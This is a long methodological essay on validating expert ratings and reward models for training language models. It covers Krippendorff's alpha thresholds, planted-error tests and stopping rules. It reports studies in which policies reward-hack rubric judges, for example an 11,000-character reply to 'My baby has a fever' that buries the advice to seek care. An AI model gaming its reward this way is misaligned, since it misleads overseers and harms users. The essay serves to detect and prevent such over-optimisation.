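In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics, using a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

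A judge that is always too strict can't explain the downturn, because it would lower every score without changing the trend. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could have changed as the answers changed.

A stronger training judge reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

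Even when the policy was trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of medical prompts when it judged without the rubric. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

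*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to expert judgement because its independent check uses criteria written by physicians and withheld from training, although a language model applied them. Training on medical rubrics raised the model's score on the kind of criteria used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

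The researchers attribute most of the fall to the way the rubric adds up points. If every criterion earns points separately, a model can make up for missing the crucial decision by collecting several easy points. They could see this before training, by editing the untrained model's answers:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | About +1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
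| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

A laboratory that ran a planted-error test would therefore have had reason not to use this reward. When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if all its criteria were met, the final score on the physicians' criteria was 34.9 instead of 26.0, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Limiting answer length barely helped.

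The damage depends on the task. When the researchers trained models on writing rubrics, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained models' answers almost every time.

### Experiments with human experts

Two studies asked human experts to judge the results of optimisation, though neither followed their ratings through a training run.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on edits that skilled writers had made to AI-generated paragraphs. For each of 100 drafts, they then generated 20 revisions and kept the one with the highest reward. Nine professional writers ranked this revision against the original draft and a randomly chosen revision. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.58 for the highest-reward revision, 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft.

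Writers also agreed with the reward model more often when the difference in reward was larger. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the two scores differed by at most half a point, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. So choosing from 20 revisions produced gains that experts could see. But both the editors and the judges came from creative writing programmes, so some of the gain may reflect a shared taste.

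In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans, a task very close to the laboratory's. They used rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers, and experts later judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. A copy of the starting model graded the plans during training.

The training judge's scores kept rising, but after about step 120 they diverged from those of a stronger model. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. They recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with the starting model's for 100 research goals:

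| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes a more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Training improved the plans overall but made them less feasible. There were signs of this during training, when the stronger model's scores for cost and effort got worse while the training judge's improved. A laboratory that tracked only an overall score would have missed the problem.

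The experts saw only this one version, so we don't know whether their ratings would also have diverged from the reward after step 120. No one carried out the plans either, so the experts' view that the trained model's plans would lead to better outcomes is a prediction. Similar predictions about AI-generated ideas proved too optimistic in the study by Si and colleagues.

### A reward based on citations

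In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations instead of expert ratings. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair having clearly more citations. They then trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and publication dates.

On 904 pairs of papers published in 2025, after the training period, the larger judge was right 83.1% of the time, up from 71.7% before training, and the smaller judge was right 80.9% of the time, up from 64.7%. An answer counted only if the judge chose the same paper in both orders. In every pair, the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser, so the test left out close calls. The papers had at most about a year and a half to collect citations.

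Tong and colleagues then used the smaller judge as a reward. The policy read a paper's title and abstract and wrote a title and abstract for a follow-up study. The judge compared each idea with the others in its batch, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

Three other language models compared the trained policy's ideas with those of the untrained version, and the majority vote decided each comparison. The trained policy won for 81.5% of 200 starting papers and for 83.0% of another 200 published later. But the three models judged which paper would get more citations, the same question the reward model had answered in training. If language models make the same mistakes about what gets cited, training would exploit those mistakes and the three models would still favor the trained policy.

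When Tong and colleagues trained a policy against the smaller judge as it was before citation training, that policy still beat the untrained one for 73.0% of the first 200 papers. Most of the advantage therefore didn't depend on learning from citations, and the policy may have learned to write what language models rate highly.

No human experts took part in these comparisons, and nobody measured a later outcome. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the ideas in experiments. To support their method, they report that the three-model vote picked the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. But those abstracts mostly described finished work, while the policy's ideas can include results that an experiment would not produce. The study is good evidence that a model can predict early citations, but not that training against those predictions produces more useful research.

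### Checking before training starts

The laboratory can use best-of-n sampling to test its reward model before paying for a training run. Frick and colleagues did this with up to 32 answers per prompt, and say that sampling at this scale shifts a model's outputs about as far as reinforcement learning typically does. On a set of coding problems, many reward models began to pick worse answers as the number of answers to choose from grew.

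The laboratory writes 40 new briefs and has the policy produce 16 proposals for each. For each brief, six experts rate the proposal with the highest reward and one chosen at random, without knowing which is which. Three of the experts come from the original panel, and the other three form a second panel whose members contributed nothing to the reward model and, if possible, trained in a different research tradition.

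If the second panel doesn't share the first panel's error, its ratings should rise by 1.08 points while the first panel's rise by 1.73. The difference of 0.65 estimates how much of the first panel's apparent gain comes from that error. With 40 briefs, each of these figures has a margin of error of about ±0.6 points, so the laboratory could only just detect the difference. The difference might also come from the second panel's own preferences, and it wouldn't include any error common to both panels.

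These 480 readings would cost about $24,000 at $50 each, or about $7,000 if the proposals were only two pages long.

### Checks at fixed points in training

Once training starts, the laboratory repeats the expert ratings at steps 50, 100, 200 and 400, each time with new briefs. The experts compare one proposal from the current policy with one from the starting model, again without knowing which is which. The first check has to be early. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that its models' score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 training steps and ended at 23.8.

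Between these checks, a strong language model from a different developer can grade the policy's proposals every 20 steps or so. Its grades can give an early warning but can't replace the experts' judgments. In Goel and colleagues' study, a panel of leading models agreed only weakly with the experts' majority view (kappa 0.30).

Mahmoud and colleagues offer another signal for rubric-based training that takes little compute. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In their four main runs, this signal correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the stronger judges' scores. It peaked within 100 steps of when those scores peaked, even when the training reward was still rising. But it measures how well the policy has learned the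 rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric rewards the right things.

At each expert check, the two methodologists also plant new errors in the policy's latest proposals, because errors planted in the original 120 would not show whether the reward model can still find faults in the policy's new writing style. If removing a control group lowered the reward by 0.9 standard deviations before training and lowers it by only 0.2 now, the policy has learned to write in a way that hides such faults from the reward model.

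### When to stop

The laboratory sets its stopping rule before training, as it did the limits for its other tests. It stops if any of these things happens:

- The second panel's ratings fail to reach a new high at two expert checks in a row.
- The first panel's gain exceeds the second panel's by more than one point.
- Serious planted errors lower the reward by less than half as much as they did before training.
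- The experts rate the proposals as clearly less feasible than the starting model's, even if their overall ratings have risen.

The first condition requires two checks because a single disappointing result could easily be chance. Even if quality had stopped changing, the second panel's average would fall from one check to the next about half the time.

After stopping training, the laboratory goes back to the version that the second panel rated highest. That rating will be somewhat too high, because the version was chosen partly for ratings that were high by chance. If four versions were equally good, the highest-rated one would appear about 0.3 points better than it was. A final comparison with the starting model therefore needs new briefs and experts who played no part in the choice.

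The laboratory can also add the first panel's new ratings to the training data, build a better reward model and start again. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank over repeated rounds. The laboratory must keep the second panel's ratings out of the new training data, or it will need another panel for the next round.

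## Deciding which combination of tests is enough

The laboratory's experts agree fairly well, repeat most of their scores and give damaged proposals lower scores, and the reward model's scores closely match theirs. To decide whether this is enough, the laboratory has to ask what else could produce such results and what it wants to use the scores for.

### Rival explanations for good-looking scores

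Suppose the experts don't recognise useful proposals at all. Their scores could still look respectable for at least five reasons:

- Random noise: a few ratings happened to agree.
- Personal taste: each expert has firm preferences that colleagues don't share.
- A shared surface cue: the experts all respond to something in the text, such as polish or the name of a fashionable method.
- A real but irrelevant trait: the experts correctly perceive something about a proposal, such as how careful its author is, but the score is supposed to measure something else.
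- A drifted standard: the scores suited the field when the experts gave them, but the field has moved on.

The table shows which tests can expose which explanation.

| Test | Random noise | Personal taste | Shared surface cue | Irrelevant trait | Drifted standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Retest after four weeks | Yes | No | No | No | No |
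| Statistical estimates of accuracy | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Planted errors | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Harmless edits | No | No | Yes, if someone suspects the cue | No | No |
| Comparison with novices | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Second panel from another background | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Delayed outcomes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Too late |
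| Old proposals rated again each year | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Together, an agreement test and a retest separate noise and taste from the 1.6 of variance that the experts share. But that 1.6 also includes cues, irrelevant traits and outdated standards, so a panel that scored only polish could get the same results on both tests as the laboratory's panel.

Planted errors would expose that panel, because its scores wouldn't fall. Harmless edits can expose experts who judge a proposal properly but add a point for a fashionable method, which planted errors would miss.

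It is harder to detect when experts are scoring an irrelevant trait. Experts who score an author's carefulness, for example, will mark down planted errors, and will probably do so better than novices. The laboratory could detect this by testing whether scores fall when a proposal's question is made less important but the work stays just as careful, or by waiting for outcomes.

The laboratory can detect drift by mixing 20 old proposals into each new round of rating. If the experts now rank them differently, the earlier scores no longer reflect the current standard.

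### Forum AI's two tests

Goldfarb and colleagues use a rule with two parts at Forum AI. Two experts who apply the standards separately should reach a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. The automated judge should then reach an F1 above 0.70 against the experts' final labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the judge is right when it gives a label with how many of the experts' uses of that label it reproduces. On held-out items, the results were:

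| Standard | Agreement between experts (95% interval) | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
| State-controlled source | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |

Three of the four standards pass both parts. But only type of source has an interval entirely above 0.67, so the data don't clearly separate the two narrow passes from the narrow failure.

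The F1 limit can also be too easy to meet when one label is rare. If 10% of sources were state-controlled, a judge that never flagged any would score 0.85 on an F1 average that gives common labels more weight, and 0.47 on one that weights both labels equally. Forum AI's judge scores well on both, with 0.97 and 0.95 respectively.

Agreement between the two experts limits noise and personal taste, but neither part of the rule tests whether they rely on the same misleading cue. Suppose both experts mistake formal, heavily hedged prose for neutral prose. They would agree with each other, and a judge that learned to favour hedging would get a high F1 for copying them. The rule could miss an irrelevant trait in the same way. Drift is easier to address because Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their test set unchanged between rounds, and new experts could relabel that part.

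They also compared their judge with two that AI coding agents had built without the experts' standards. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. The standards therefore contain something the agents didn't work out for themselves, but it may be only a convention of this panel, which would produce the same gap.

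When the expert-guided judge ranked whole responses by the quality of their sources, its ranking correlated with the experts' at only 0.37 (interval 0.26 to 0.48). Perhaps most responses had similar averages, which would lower the correlation. But this is still the most important result for training, because a reward model has to rank whole responses. A developer who looked only at the F1 of 0.97 for state-controlled sources would expect a much higher correlation.

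### Where 0.67 and 0.80 come from

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta trace the 0.80 cut-off to a comment in a 1980 textbook by Klaus Krippendorff. He was describing content analysis, in which people code texts by hand and researchers then look for correlations between the codes. He wrote that these correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. Computational linguists adopted the cut-offs after Carletta urged them to borrow content analysts' methods in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996).

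Krippendorff has been stricter than many people who cite him. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) quotes him calling 0.667 the "lowest conceivable limit", and he later described even 0.800 as "a pretty low standard". In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he also warns that two coders may not be enough, and that discussion between coders or thorough but undocumented training produces deceptively high agreement figures. He ranks agreement between people above one person's consistency, but below accuracy against a trusted standard, which he notes is rarely available.

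A simulation by Reidsma and Carletta showed that the original reason for the 0.80 threshold doesn't carry over to reward models. They generated 3,000 items with known labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the coders' mistakes were random, the network learned the true pattern even from unreliable labels. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and testing it against the coders' own labels made it look better than it was. This happened only when kappa was below about 0.55 if the features predicted the true label very strongly, but it could happen even above 0.8 if they predicted it weakly.

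The laboratory's alpha of 0.40 for single ratings therefore doesn't rule out training on them, and even an alpha of 0.85 wouldn't guarantee that training on them was safe. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagree. If the disagreements are random, you shouldn't be able to predict one coder's labels on those items from the other's. A correlation would be a warning, but the test can miss some patterns, so finding no correlation doesn't prove that the disagreements are random.

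Other organisations use different limits. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, Google's guide for people who build AI features into websites, recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 on 30 to 50 examples, which Forum AI's political-lean standard would probably have met. But with 40 examples, half of them passes, a measured kappa of 0.61 has a confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.86. The guide also sensibly recommends checking whether the task is too easy when agreement exceeds 0.80. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, which follows Krippendorff, specifies 81 codings to establish a minimum of 0.667 when two people use four equally common labels, and 139 to establish a minimum of 0.800.

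The guide also tells developers to treat the experts' majority vote as ground truth, so a mistake that most of the experts share counts as the right answer.

### Validity for a particular use

The measurement theorist Michael Kane offers a better starting point than a general cut-off. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies his approach to machine learning. A team first sets out every inference between the scores and the decision it wants to make, then gathers evidence for each one. The team is validating an interpretation or use of the scores, and more ambitious claims need more evidence, as *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) stresses in its summary of Kane.

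Evidence that supports one use of a metric doesn't support another without further argument. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a new benchmark, therefore separates four uses of its results. Results good enough to send a faulty test item for human review may not be good enough to support a conclusion about how a model behaves.

Testing each step separately may not be enough. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that well-supported links "don't automatically make a warranted chain". For example, the laboratory's expert scores correlate at 0.45 with outcomes, after correction for noise in the outcomes, and its reward model's scores correlate at 0.85 with the experts' scores. Both correlations look acceptable, but the reward model's own correlation with outcomes could still be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.85. Only a direct comparison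 between the reward model's scores and the outcomes can narrow that range.

Sometimes two links in the evidence don't connect because they concern different kinds of proposal. For example, the experts' scores may predict outcomes for proposals written by people, while the reward model scores proposals written by a language model.

### A rule that depends on the use

The table below is a reasoned proposal, not an established standard. It covers scores that make a prediction, as the laboratory's do. Each use also needs the tests listed for the uses above it. A veto rules out the use until the team fixes the problem.

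| Use | Tests to add | Vetoes | Failures a team can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing model versions | Agreement on outputs from those versions; planted errors; harmless edits to features that differ between the versions | Serious errors don't lower the scores; a harmless feature could explain the whole difference | Noise and strictness, if the same large panel rates both versions blind |
| Filtering outputs | Retest; planted errors checked against the actual cut-off; agreement on the rarer verdict | The filter lets through too many fatal errors | False alarms, if a person reads what the filter rejects |
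| Light training with monitoring | Comparison with novices; reward model tests on withheld proposals and experts; best-of-n check by a second panel; expert checks during training | A harmless edit raises the reward by more than a minor error lowers it; the second panel sees no gain | Missing outcomes, if training is short and experts can stop it |
| Training with the score as the main objective | Outcomes for proposals by the trained model and by the starting model; old proposals rated again | No measurable gain in outcomes; a known cue still raises the reward | Noise and personal taste, if the team adds experts |

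Light training here means at most a few hundred steps, with experts regularly rating new outputs. The score is the main objective when little else constrains the policy and training continues as long as the score rises.

A team can offset noise and personal taste by hiring more experts, but this doesn't correct a bias that comes from experts responding to the same cue. Training a model on the metric also makes that cue more common in the model's outputs, so a bias the team could tolerate when comparing two models is enough to rule out the metric for training.

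Experts who do no better than novices don't trigger a veto at any level, because the scores may still be valid.

When comparing two versions, the team should measure how well the experts agree on those versions' outputs. If both versions' proposals are all as good as the better half of the original 120, the reliability of the six experts' average score falls from 0.83 to about 0.64. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem in benchmarks, where high overall reliability can hide low reliability among the strongest models.

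### When the experts set the standard

For constitutive scores, such as ratings of elegance or neutrality, a second independent panel replaces outcomes. The planted-defect test is still required at every level.

If the second panel applies the first panel's written standards, it tests whether other people can use them. Forum AI has done this with experts who took no part in writing the standards. If the second panel instead writes its own standards, it tests whether equally qualified people would want different ones.

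Suppose two panels of six experts rate the same 120 answers using their own standards, and each panel's average ratings have a reliability of 0.83. If the panels had the same idea of neutrality, their averages would correlate at about 0.83. If the correlation were 0.50, only about 60% of the variance shared within each panel would also be shared between the panels. A developer who trained a policy on either panel's scores would then be teaching it one school's view of neutrality.

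Planting defects in answers tests whether experts follow their own standard. Under Forum AI's neutrality standards, an answer should avoid describing the two sides' statements in unequal terms. A tester could take a neutral answer and change one verb, so one party "explains" its policy while the other "claims" its policy works. If the verdict stays the same, either the edit was too slight to matter or the experts aren't applying the rule. The tester can also swap the parties' names in an answer where their positions are otherwise equivalent, which shouldn't change the verdict.

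A single label can hide how divided the experts are. When Forum AI's experts disagree for what the company considers good reasons, it asks a larger group and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. If those labels were used to train a reward model, a 5–4 verdict would count the same as a unanimous one. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to mark such cases as ambiguous, which would let a developer exclude them from training or give them less weight.

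### A verdict on the laboratory's scores

The laboratory's experts lower their scores by 0.4 points for minor errors and 2.0 for fatal ones, and they outperform the novices. But suppose they also score a proposal 1.0 point higher when it calls ordinary regression "machine learning".

The laboratory can use the scores to compare model versions. With 60 proposals from each version and all six experts rating them blind, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.5 points. But the laboratory must first check how often each version uses fashionable labels. If the new version relabels ordinary methods in half of its proposals and the old one never does, the new version gains half a point without being any better.

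The scores are not good enough to filter proposals on their own. Undamaged proposals average 5.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Rejecting everything below 4 would exclude 14% of the undamaged proposals and still let through about 36% of those with a fatal error. A 2.0-point drop is easy to see when comparing twins, but a proposal being filtered has no twin to compare it with, and a good proposal with a fatal error can still outscore a mediocre one without it. The laboratory should ask the experts directly whether a proposal has a fatal flaw, test that question with planted errors, and use the score only as a first screen.

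Even light training has to wait, because if the reward model has copied the experts' bias, relabelling a method with a fashionable term raises a proposal's score by more than twice as much as a minor error lowers it. That failure rules out training regardless of the other test results. To correct the bias, the laboratory can add pairs of proposals that differ only in the method's label to the training data, giving both proposals in each pair the same score. It can then test the new reward model with fashionable terms that weren't in those pairs. If the model passes, and a second panel prefers its top choice from 16 proposals to a random one, training can begin with the planned expert checks and stopping rules.

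The laboratory should not yet make the score its main objective. The scores correlate at 0.35 with outcomes, but with only 30 projects, this could be due to chance. Even if 0.35 is the true correlation, only about a quarter of the variance the experts share would reflect usefulness as later reviewers judge it. If picking the best of 16 proposals then raised the experts' ratings by 1.73 points, only about 0.4 points would reflect a gain in that usefulness.

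After light training, the laboratory could test the gain directly by carrying out 30 proposals from the trained model and 30 from the starting model, for about $172,000 plus computing costs. If the outcome scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the margin of error would be about ±0.65 points, so the laboratory could detect a gain of one point. It could easily miss a gain of 0.4 points, but a gain that small would be a poor reason to train harder on this score.

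### Arbitrary limits and missing outcomes

Conventional limits are largely arbitrary. The guide to *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), a software package for calculating alpha, calls anything from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" agreement but adds that the right threshold may depend on the context. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) still uses the old thresholds of 0.667 and 0.80. The same alpha can also describe very different data. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally* gives two data sets that both have an alpha of 0.33, while a measure designed to show how far agreement exceeds chance gives 0.26 for one and 0.98 for the other.

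A team can often derive a limit from its own decision instead of relying on a convention. If the laboratory only cares about differences of a full point between model versions, the variance components show that 60 proposals from each are plenty. For a filter, it can work out how many fatal errors it could tolerate letting through. The team still has to choose which consequences are acceptable, but other people can examine and dispute that choice.

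The team can also allow three verdicts, to avoid treating 0.65 and 0.69 as different in kind. A standard passes if the whole interval is above the limit, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise needs more data. Under that rule, Forum AI's type-of-source standard would pass and the other three would remain undecided. To reach a verdict on neutrality if its value stays at 0.72, Forum AI would need roughly 900 items instead of 160, and probably more than two experts.

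The more serious objection is that requiring outcome data would block most useful training on expert judgement. Medical advice and policy analysis can take years to prove right or wrong, and a developer who can't use expert scores may train on something worse, such as the preferences of people who don't know the subject. The fair comparison is with that alternative, and a score that correlates at only 0.45 with quality may well be better.

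This is a good argument for light training, which the proposed rule allows without outcomes. Chakrabarty and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both achieved gains that experts could see, and neither team had to wait years for outcomes.

The argument is weaker for training until the score stops rising. As the policy's proposals become less like those the experts have rated, the experts' past accuracy becomes a poorer guide to their accuracy on new ones, and the alternative reward may by then be no worse. Developers who want to train that long can collect outcomes in stages. They can train briefly, carry out a sample of the resulting proposals, and have the second panel rate what the policy writes while they wait for the results.
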